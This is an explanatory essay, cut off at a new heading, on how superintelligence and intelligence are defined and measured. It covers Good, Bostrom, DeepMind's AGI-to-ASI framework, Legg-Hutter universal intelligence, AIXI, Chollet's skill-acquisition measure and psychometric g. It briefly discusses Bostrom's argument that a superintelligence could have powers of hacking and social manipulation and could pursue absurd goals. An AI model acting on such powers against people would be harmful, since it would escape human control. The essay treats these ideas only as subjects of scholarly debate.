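# What "intelligence" means in superintelligence: the ways a system could be smarter and how they relate

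## What do people mean when they call a system superintelligent?

Philosophers, AI researchers and AI companies mostly use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, including persuasion, strategy and writing as well as mathematics and engineering. They usually discuss it alongside a lower milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is an AI system roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Forecasters describe both as "smarter than humans". That phrase seems to imply a single scale for ranking people and machines. Researchers disagree about whether such a scale exists, partly because their definitions differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests.

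### Definitions in use

The usual starting point is the "ultraintelligent machine" described by Good (1966, usually dated 1965), a British statistician and colleague of Alan Turing. He defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". This is a very high standard because it covers every intellectual activity and every person. Good argued that since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He thought people would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

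The definition most people now quote comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) cites it as the formal version of Good's idea, but Bostrom's wording is looser. "Virtually all" allows exceptions. "Of interest" excludes abilities nobody cares about, though someone has to decide which those are. "Humans" could mean typical people or the best specialists, whereas Good plainly meant the best. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom also sets higher standards. One is parity with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and another is a "strong superintelligence" that vastly exceeds that capability.

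*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a much stricter definition. It defines AGI as a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly the size of an entire research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem. It must do so on virtually every kind of task, and in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

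The human team in this comparison may use only the technology and culture of 2010. Without a cutoff, the experts could spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then give it the problem, so no system could be guaranteed to beat them. Genewein and colleagues also considered a different test, on which a system counts as ASI once adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set this test aside because it is harder to pass, possibly much harder if people can keep amplifying themselves with AI, and because readers could easily forget that someone still has to use the system to make things people find worthwhile.

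These definitions disagree about some systems. Imagine a system that far outdoes the best living specialist in every field but cannot match what ten thousand such specialists achieve together in a decade. It would meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but Genewein and colleagues would place it short of ASI. All the definitions require breadth. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are each superhuman at only one task, so neither qualifies under any of them.

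The phrase has also been used much more loosely in US politics since September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that, for now, the two terms mean the same thing.

### How the word "intelligence" shifts

All these definitions rest on a word that none of them pins down. James Fodor, in *Critique of Superintelligence*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, called this the biggest problem with Bostrom's book. He found Bostrom using "intelligence" in three ways:

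- the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans perform;
- a measurable quantity on a single dimension, a general cognitive effectiveness much like IQ;
- skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.

Fodor objects that Bostrom switches between these meanings partway through an argument, as in his argument about self-improvement. A machine that can do all human cognitive tasks can build AI, so it can work on its own successor. This step uses the task meaning. But the conclusion that its intelligence will then grow exponentially requires intelligence to be a quantity. If *I* stands for intelligence and a system improves itself in proportion to the intelligence it already has, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, and *I* grows exponentially. If intelligence isn't a single quantity, there is no *I* to put in the equation. There may be only a collection of separate skills,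 each needing its own improvement, in the right balance with the others.

Whether a superintelligent system would have what Bostrom calls cognitive superpowers, which include hacking, social manipulation and technology research, also depends on the definition. A system that exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task would have them all. A system that is excellent only at prediction and planning might not, Fodor argues, because manipulating people or doing science takes much more than that. The definition also matters for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine's level of intelligence places no real limit on its final goals, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to make paperclips. Fodor finds this plausible for a pure planner but very hard to believe of a system that does everything humans do with their minds, since humans also ponder moral dilemmas and examine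 their own desires.

He summed up his judgements in a grid, where "quick takeoff" means a rapid climb from human level to far above it.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Quick takeoff | All the superpowers | Absurd goals | Goals that never change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performing human tasks | highly unlikely | highly likely | highly unlikely | unlikely |
| Quantity on one dimension | likely | highly unlikely | unclear | unclear |
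| Prediction and planning | unclear | highly unlikely | likely | likely |

No row has every outcome rated likely, which Fodor considers fatal to the argument. He admits that the ratings are vague and subjective, and some of them look too confident. Prediction and planning are mental skills, so a system that is superintelligent by Bostrom's definition has them too, and an argument can appeal to them without changing the definition. On goals, one reader replied that many people in history understood literature and moral philosophy deeply and still wanted terrible things.

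Fodor's point about takeoff is harder to dismiss. The same reader suggested that an AI could improve along several variables at once, and Fodor answered that the case for self-sustaining growth then becomes significantly weaker. He is right that the burden of proof shifts. Several abilities can grow explosively together if gains in each one feed the others, but anyone arguing for such growth has to show that they do, whereas an equation with one variable has the feedback built in.

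Like Fodor, Vinding (2018) judged most talk of superintelligence to be conceptually confused, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, makes a decent argument for the other side. People are better than mice at building submarines, particle accelerators and pharmaceuticals. Evolution cannot have prepared human brains specifically for any of these, so whatever gives humans the advantage must be fairly general. This is good evidence that some abilities help with a huge range of problems, and against the view that the mind is a collection of unrelated skills. It doesn't settle whether there is one such ability or several, or whether a machine would have the same ones.

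### The linear model

The quantity meaning depends on what Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, call the linear model, the assumption that all minds can be ranked, at least roughly, on a single scale from less to more intelligent. This assumption is about rank, not speed. People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept it, and often need to, because plotting intelligence against time requires a scale of intelligence for the vertical axis.

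In 2014 Bostrom put the most advanced AI far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric of general ability. In his account of machine progress, a later machine reaches that baseline, and a still later one matches humanity as a whole. "Narrow" AI, meaning a system that does one thing or a few, ranks near the bottom of this scale even when it beats everyone alive at its speciality. A chess program ranks low, for example, because it can't do other tasks, such as finding its way to city hall.

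Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the model, mainly because no fact about minds settles which tasks an overall intelligence score should include or how to weight them. Suppose you list every kind of cognitive task, give each a weight, measure a system on all of them and combine the results, perhaps with a formula that penalizes gross incompetence at anything important. A colleague with a different but equally reasonable list or set of weights could get a very different score. Vision, for example, is hard to place. Working out where the objects are in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to group it with solving verbal puzzles. Yet leaving it out would ignore a large part of what most people's minds do.

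They propose dropping the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence altogether. The technology writer Kelly (2017) was also suspicious of it, and had already called superhuman AI a myth in *The AI Cargo Cult*. Genewein and colleagues keep a single scale, at least as an idealisation. They use the Legg-Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks with simpler tasks weighted more, to describe a continuum from AGI to ASI and beyond. But they accept that a real system may have an uneven, or "jagged", profile, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others.

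### Ability profiles and dominance

We can still compare some minds without the linear model. An ability profile lists a system's level on each of many abilities and does not add the levels up. For example, we could compare three systems on two abilities, writing proofs and negotiating.

| System | Proofs | Negotiation | Average, equal weights | Average, three quarters of the weight on negotiation |
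|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |

With equal weights, A scores higher than B, but B scores higher if negotiation gets three quarters of the weight. More generally, if proofs get weight *w* and negotiation gets 1 − *w*, A scores 3 + 6*w* and B always scores 5, so A leads only when *w* is above one third, and the profiles don't determine *w*.

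C scores 8 + 2*w*, which is higher than the other two scores for every possible *w*, because C is better than both A and B at proofs and at negotiation. When one system is at least as good as another on every ability and better on some, it dominates the other and ranks higher under any positive weighting. C's dominance also keeps it first under formulas that are not averages. If each system is scored by its weakest ability, C gets 8, B gets 5 and A gets 3. If each is scored by its strongest, C gets 10, A gets 9 and B gets 5, so A and B swap places.

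"Smarter" is therefore well defined when comparing C with either A or B, but comparing A with B requires first saying what the abilities are wanted for. More testing would not settle that comparison, because the table already includes every score. An employer whose work is half proofs and half negotiation should pick A, but that ranking depends on the job.

This makes the older definitions look better. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human on every ability by a wide margin, so his definition needs no weights and no single scale. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions but keeps most of this benefit. Suppose a machine leads people by 4 points on 98 abilities out of 100 and trails them by 10 on the other two. To rank people higher, you would have to put at least about 29 percent of the total weight on those two abilities. Someone might justify that if the two were essential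 to everything else, but they would have to argue for it.

Systems below that level are harder to compare with people. Genewein and colleagues describe current AI models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. Such a model has a profile like A's and a human has one like B's, so we can't say which is smarter without weighting their abilities. Genewein and colleagues also expect the first AGI to be superhuman on many tasks from the start. It might come close to dominating the median person but still do worse than a specialist in her own field, so "human-level" would be an awkward name for it.

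Dominance has its own weakness because it depends on how finely one divides the abilities. C's 8 for negotiation might be the average of 12 for drafting terms and 4 for reading the other side's mood, where B has 4 and 6. On this longer list, C no longer dominates B, because B is better at reading mood. Chilson and Schwitzgebel insist that no definitive list of abilities exists. If they are right, the choice of list can be arbitrary in the same way they found the weights to be. A system can withstand a few such splits only if it has a wide lead almost everywhere.

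How often one mind dominates another also depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. If ten abilities varied independently, one of two randomly chosen systems would dominate the other about once in 512 draws, because the same system would have to be better at all ten, and each system has an even chance of being better at any one of them. If systems ranked in the same order on every ability, one of any two unequal systems would always dominate the other, and the linear model would be right about the order of minds.

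## Can intelligence be defined as a single quantity?

The linear model would be better supported if someone could define intelligence so that every mind, human or machine, gets one number. Several researchers have tried, and the most ambitious definition is precise enough that mathematicians have proved where it fails. How promising such a definition seems depends partly on what one thinks intelligence is.

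### Realism and pluralism

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes two views that AI researchers hold, mostly without saying so. Realists think intelligence is one universal capacity, which people, dolphins and AI systems all have to some degree. Pluralists think it is many capacities with no common measure, each suited to a particular kind of agent in particular surroundings.

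| Question | Realism | Pluralism |
|---|---|---|
| What is intelligence? | One computational process that every intelligent system approximates | Many processes that do not reduce to one |
| How can we study it? | As a universal process that science can discover | Only in the setting where each process developed |
| Can we rank different systems? | Yes, by how closely they approximate the universal process | No, because there is no shared standard |

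Pluralists use desert ants to argue that there is no best way to navigate. An ant gets home across featureless ground by keeping track of how far it has walked and in which directions. The same method would fail badly in a forest, where obstacles make it better to steer by landmarks. Realists reply that ants and humans solve the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, with different solutions. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is the observer's description, and that the ant has no such problem.

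The realists have the stronger argument here, since an observer's description can be accurate and anyone can measure how far from the nest an ant ends up. But agreeing on the problem isn't enough to rank the two methods, because each does better in some conditions. Realism doesn't strictly require a full ranking either. Oldenburg and colleagues point out that a realist can accept that different systems are optimal under different limits on time or memory. So someone can be a realist about the underlying process and still doubt the linear model.

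Pluralism also has a drawback. If every strategy that suits its surroundings counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists should then ask about other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents. Many researchers mix the two views. For example, some believe in one universal process but test each ability separately because nobody has a workable universal test.

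### The Legg-Hutter score

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out the strongest realist proposal in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions from psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed this definition mathematically.

In their setup, an agent chooses actions one at a time. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after a few rounds and change the guess.

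The score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. It includes the rule for handing out rewards, so it is a task as well as a world.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
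- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular universal computer, called the reference machine.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score, which lies between 0 and 1.

A long string has low Kolmogorov complexity if it follows a simple pattern. For example, a short program can print a trillion zeros in a loop, whereas most irregular strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

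The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight on each environment, and it halves with every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite total. They favoured simple environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests already reward people for using this principle. A sensible person asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a polynomial exists that fits all four numbers and continues with 58.

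*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in making decisions but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give more weight to success in simple worlds. The objection has some force, because the razor is advice about what to believe and the weighting needs a further argument. Legg and Hutter argue that a test of intelligence should, on average, reward agents for using the razor well.

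The score gives sensible results for simple cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because chess is only one environment, and a fairly complex one. A crude program that records which actions led to reward after which observations scores higher, because it can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter were much less sure about people. Because the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, they thought a person might not score that high compared with some machine-learning algorithms. That would make it hard to use the score to define "smarter than human".

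### AIXI and the problem of computing it

Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that gets the highest possible score. At each step it goes through every program that could be producing its experience and rules out those that conflict with what it has observed. It gives simpler programs more weight among those that remain, then takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future.

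AIXI performs best on average across environments, but not in every one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with built-in knowledge of Earth do better than AIXI on Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI.

No computer can run AIXI, because no computer can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. To be sure you have found the shortest program for something, you have to rule out every shorter one. Some of these run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which. If you find a 40-bit program, you know that the complexity is at most 40 bits, but you may never learn whether a 35-bit program would eventually produce the same result. Even if someone supplied the complexities, planning over all possible futures would take far too much computation. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012)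 therefore describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. Researchers have built programs that approximate it, but Genewein and colleagues warn that the brute-force versions need very rapid increases in computing power to achieve linear gains in intelligence.

This doesn't invalidate the definition. Legg and Hutter compare it to the definition of randomness, which is mathematically precise even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. Statisticians run a limited set of checks instead. Similarly, a tester could run an agent in a sample of environments and weight the results. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses the problem of building a practical test.

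Another option is to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure that also counts how long a program takes to run. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test did this for letter sequences. An easy item is the sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m and has a complexity of 9. People have taken the test, and the results were intuitively reasonable.

The bigger problem with the Legg-Hutter score is that there may be no definite quantity to estimate. If there were one, even a rough estimate could be useful.

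### How the reference machine changes the ranking

The shortest program for a task depends on the machine that runs it, just as the shortest way to say something depends on the language. Suppose there are only three tasks, and their order of complexity on one reference machine is reversed on another.

| Task | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Complexity and weight on machine 1 | Complexity and weight on machine 2 |
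|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1 bit, 0.5 | 3 bits, 0.125 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 2 bits, 0.25 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 1 bit, 0.5 |
| Score on machine 1 | 0.525 | 0.5 | | |
| Score on machine 2 | 0.2625 | 0.65 | | |

A leads narrowly on machine 1, and B leads by a wide margin on machine 2. Neither agent has changed at all.

Legg and Hutter conceded that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine. They were partly reassured by a theorem that switching machines changes any complexity by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates between the two. But the theorem does little to keep a ranking stable. If the translator in each direction is up to *c* bits long, each weight can grow or shrink by a factor of 2^*c*. The theorem then guarantees that agent A will stay ahead of agent B only if A's score is more than 2^(2*c*)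 times B's. With a ten-bit translator, that guarantee would require A's score to be about a million times B's.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI stick to an arbitrary computable policy, even "do nothing". They designed a machine that assigns a high prior probability to an environment that seems normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. An AIXI built on this machine will follow the policy for as long as it expects even a modest reward from doing so, because any alternative looks disastrous, and so it never discovers that the danger isn't real.

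This construction has drastic consequences for the score:

- An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the score uses another.
- Any computable agent, including one that does nothing, gets almost the maximum score on some machine.

They also showed that a score can be rigged against any particular AIXI by putting nearly all the weight on an environment that gives no reward ever again if the agent makes that AIXI's first move, and the full reward if it makes any other. That AIXI then scores close to 0, while an agent that makes a different first move scores close to 1.

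Prediction doesn't have this problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, notes that when the task is only to predict a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Evidence soon contradicts a bad prediction, but an agent that acts also decides what evidence it sees, so it can avoid the experiment that would correct its mistake.

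One system dominates another if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. This comparison needs no weights, but Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever choose differently, some environment leads them to that choice and then rewards one forever and the other never, while a different environment does the reverse. Dominance is therefore only useful for a restricted list of tasks. Once the list includes every computable task, any ranking has to come from the weights.

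Nobody has found a principled way to choose the reference machine. Markus Müller tried weighting machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the procedure doesn't yield an answer. Legg and Hutter suggested using a simple machine, and expected that swapping one simple machine for another would make only a minor difference to highly intelligent agents. This may well be true, and Leike and Hutter's adversarial machines don't refute it.

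Another idea is to allow only machines that need a short translator to or from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. This rule also might not exclude the problematic machines. In one version of Leike and Hutter's machine, AIXI abandons the fixed policy only when it expects a reward below 0.01. That version can run an ordinary machine's programs with only seven extra bits.

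*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, treats the score more loosely. It describes its use of the score as "not literal" and uses it to think about what happens as the range of tasks gets broader. The paper suggests that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. It acknowledges that a strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees and require strong additional assumptions. This is a sensible way to use the score, but it gives up the claim to universality, because human interests now determine the weights.

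### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzle benchmarks, thinks that adding up performance is the wrong approach. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can produce skill at any task they know about in advance, either by building in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by using enormous amounts of training data. A table that stores a good response for a dense enough sample of situations could master any video game, but it would be useless outside that game.

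Chollet's main example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

He defines intelligence instead as skill-acquisition efficiency. A system is more intelligent if it gains more skill from the same prior knowledge and experience, across a range of tasks it was not prepared for. The definition also accounts for how much the new tasks differ from what the system has already encountered. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) simplifies this to the speed of skill acquisition divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed.

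Suppose two players start with the same knowledge of an unfamiliar game. One becomes competent after ten games, while the other needs ten thousand but practises day and night and ends up more skilled. Chollet would still call the first player more intelligent if the same pattern held for other new games.

His formal version separates an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it produces. For a game-playing neural network, the training process is the system and the finished network is the skill program. If an engineer writes a program to solve one IQ-test task, Chollet considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof, because all the intelligence was in the engineer.

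Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about AIXI. They say that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method, not with the trained model. This is logical, but people who worry about superintelligence usually have trained systems in mind. The distinction between a learning algorithm and a trained model is also blurry for current language models, which can learn a new task from a few examples in a prompt after training.

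The two definitions overlap, because fast learners collect more reward and so the Legg-Hutter score also favours learning quickly from data. They differ most clearly on a gigantic table that contains the right response to every situation. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent works by a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it performs well in a wide range of environments. For Chollet, the table's performance comes entirely from prior knowledge and shows no intelligence. Which definition is more useful depends on the question. A system that can break into computer networks is just as dangerous if it took a huge amount of data to train, but its learning efficiency strongly affects how well it will cope with situations its developers never anticipated.

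Critics doubt that Chollet's definition captures the whole concept of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical problem with the ARC benchmarks. They use a specific kind of abstract puzzle, so they may measure aptitude for those puzzles and not intelligence in general.

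Chollet's measure produces a number only for a chosen range of tasks, and he says that valuing one range over another is entirely subjective. He doesn't claim that his definition is the one true one. He chooses human tasks, and wants tests to assume only the knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as a basic grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and geometry. Oldenburg and colleagues classify Chollet's ARC benchmark as realist because it gives a single score, but he explicitly rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. His mathematics assumes a fixed universal machine, so it doesn't fully avoid the reference-machine problem.

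### The argument from arbitrary weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think every attempt to define intelligence as a single quantity will face their objection to the linear model, which is that nothing determines which tasks to count or how to weight them. They understand general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Even a very simple system achieves some goals in some environments, and no finite system achieves all goals in all environments. General intelligence is therefore a matter of degree along an enormous number of dimensions.

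One option is to weight those dimensions by what matters to humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that this rewards whatever our species is good at. People can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and almost any plan fails if you move the planner to the deep sea or interstellar space. Judging a language model by how its server performs in a desert without electricity would be like a dolphin judging people by how well they echolocate. The other option is to look for neutral weights, which they think is either hopeless or will produce many different scores that are equally justified.

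The argument depends mostly on that last claim, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel assert without proof. Leike and Hutter's results partly support it for the most serious neutral candidate so far. The results show that very different scores exist, but they don't show that the machines behind those scores are equally plausible.

A score with arbitrary weights can still be useful. Economists have no uniquely correct basket of goods for measuring inflation, but inflation figures are informative because sensible baskets tend to give similar results. The usefulness of an intelligence score likewise depends on how closely sensible weightings of abilities agree, which varies from case to case. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a chess program is narrower than a person by almost any plausible metric. Their argument works against a uniquely correct intelligence score, but it allows many rough comparisons.

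### Are humans general?

On a podcast in 2025, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS", disputing the assumption in much of the AGI debate that people, at least, have it. He said that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only looks general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't keep enough possible lines of play in memory.

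The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he described human brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it telling that people invented chess and 747s with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

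*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, develops his side of the argument. It says that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since programs that play far better are now fairly easy to write. In reply to Hassabis, it argues that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

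A rule that takes ten yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer has to cover 1,024 combinations of inputs. There are 2^1024 such rules, or about 10^308, and nobody could learn more than a tiny fraction of them.

Neither side's standard is very helpful. Hassabis's is too easy to meet, because an old laptop is also an approximate Turing machine and nobody thinks it has general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues' standard is too demanding, because nearly all of those 10^308 rules are patternless lists that anyone could master only by memorising every entry. These lists contain nothing to generalise, so being unable to generalise from them is not a human blind spot.

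A more useful standard is how many problems with some structure a system can learn to solve with realistic amounts of time and data. By that standard, people are impressively general but far from universal. Chollet compares human intelligence to physical fitness. Our bodies evolved for the East African savanna and can also climb Everest and play basketball, but they could not function on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people can learn linear algebra and the piano, neither of which had any role in human evolution. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They solve shape-packing puzzles well in two dimensions, much less well in three and hardly at all in four.

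Chollet concludes that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but the claim is consistent if generality comes in degrees.

### What No Free Lunch assumes

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue against general intelligence using the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It states that any two optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so one method can outperform another on some problems only by doing worse on others. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a truly general AI is not feasible.

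The theorem depends on giving every possible problem the same weight, and the same reasoning applies to learning. For example, three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1. You open two, find a 0 in both, and have to guess what is in the third. If all eight ways of filling the boxes are equally likely, the third box is as likely to contain a 1 as a 0, so what you have seen doesn't help you guess.

Now suppose that whoever filled the boxes put the same digit in all three half the time, and filled each box at random the other half. After two 0s, the third box contains a 0 five times out of six. "The same again" is now clearly the better method, and experience is useful.

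The real world is much more like the second case. Objects persist, causes mostly act nearby, and the laws of physics stay the same from day to day. As Chollet notes, those laws make our universe a specialised environment, so the problems that arise in it are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible problems. Legg and Hutter had already given a similar answer to critics who used the theorem against their score, saying that it doesn't apply because they don't weight environments equally. They accepted that some other theorem might limit how well computable agents can score, but knew of none.

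Taken literally, No Free Lunch would count against specialists as much as generalists, since no method would do better than another on average. Goldfeder and colleagues also draw a more modest lesson that still holds in a structured world, which is that a learner has to make assumptions and will do badly where they are false. This limits generality without ruling it out. A learner that relies on an assumption true only in chess will be narrow, but the assumption that objects persist is useful almost everywhere.

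Goldfeder and colleagues also make an argument about resources that doesn't depend on the theorem. They argue that a system with finite energy that tries to learn infinitely many tasks can devote almost none to each, so a system that concentrates on fewer tasks will outperform it. This assumes that every task needs its own share of the energy, but a system that learns to read or count can use those abilities in thousands of tasks. The argument is stronger for tasks that have little in common, where a specialist probably will do better. Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised algorithm may beat even AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, although AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it eventually as the set broadens.

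In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". A system qualifies if it can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and can also learn useful skills that humans lack. They would measure progress by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which is close to Chollet's approach but sets a higher standard. This is a clearer target than an AI that can do anything, and it avoids treating humans as the model of generality. But the problem of weights remains, because someone still has to decide which tasks are important and how to compare a system that adapts faster to chemistry with one that adapts faster to law.

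## What abilities make up general intelligence, and why do they go together in people?

Psychologists have been combining scores on different mental tasks for more than a century, and they found a way to calculate the weight of each score from the data. The method works, and summarises the differences between people well, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists still disagree about what causes this pattern, and it need not hold when people are compared with other kinds of mind.

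### Factor analysis and g

Suppose a thousand people take ten tests, such as defining words, doing mental arithmetic and imagining how a shape looks from another angle. Ten tests make 45 pairs, and a researcher can calculate the correlation between the scores in each pair. The researcher can then use factor analysis to look for a few unmeasured dimensions, called factors, that could account for all 45 correlations. Each test has a loading on each factor, which shows how closely the test follows that factor. If a single factor is enough, multiplying two tests' loadings gives roughly the correlation between them. For example, if vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 and arithmetic 0.7, they should correlate at about 0.56.

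The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that scores on very different tests all correlate positively. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and the single dimension that summarises it the general factor, or g. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later evidence that the pattern holds across many tests, populations and cultures, and that g typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in scores. The general factor also strongly predicts job performance, education and health.

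When researchers independently build two sets of tests to measure apparently different abilities, the general factors (g) calculated from each set correlate at above 0.95. So the arbitrariness of the weights matters much less when comparing people with each other, because sensible weightings give nearly the same results.

Although these abilities tend to go together, one person isn't usually better than another at all of them. Suppose ten abilities all correlate with one another at 0.5. The main dimension then accounts for 55 percent of the variance, which is within the usual range. If scores follow a bell curve, one of two randomly chosen people will be better at all ten abilities about 2 times in 11, compared with 1 time in 512 if the abilities were unrelated. In the remaining pairs, more than four in five, each person is better at something, so which of them ranks higher overall depends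 on how the abilities are weighted.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy

Some mental tests correlate much more strongly with each other than with the rest. A person's vocabulary, for instance, is a better guide to her general knowledge than to her skill at rotating shapes. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, explains these clusters by sorting abilities into three levels. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning, are at the bottom. They are grouped into broad abilities in the middle, and g, the general factor, is at the top. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025), nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme.

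The two best-known broad abilities are fluid reasoning, which people use on unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is mostly acquired knowledge. Others include memory, visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed. Cattell's "investment" theory holds that people use fluid reasoning to build up knowledge, which would explain why the two correlate. But the parts of human intelligence are separable even though they correlate. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) note in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* that fluid reasoning peaks in early adulthood while knowledge tends to keep improving. Brain damage can also impair one ability and leave others largely intact.

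### Thurstone, Gardner and Sternberg

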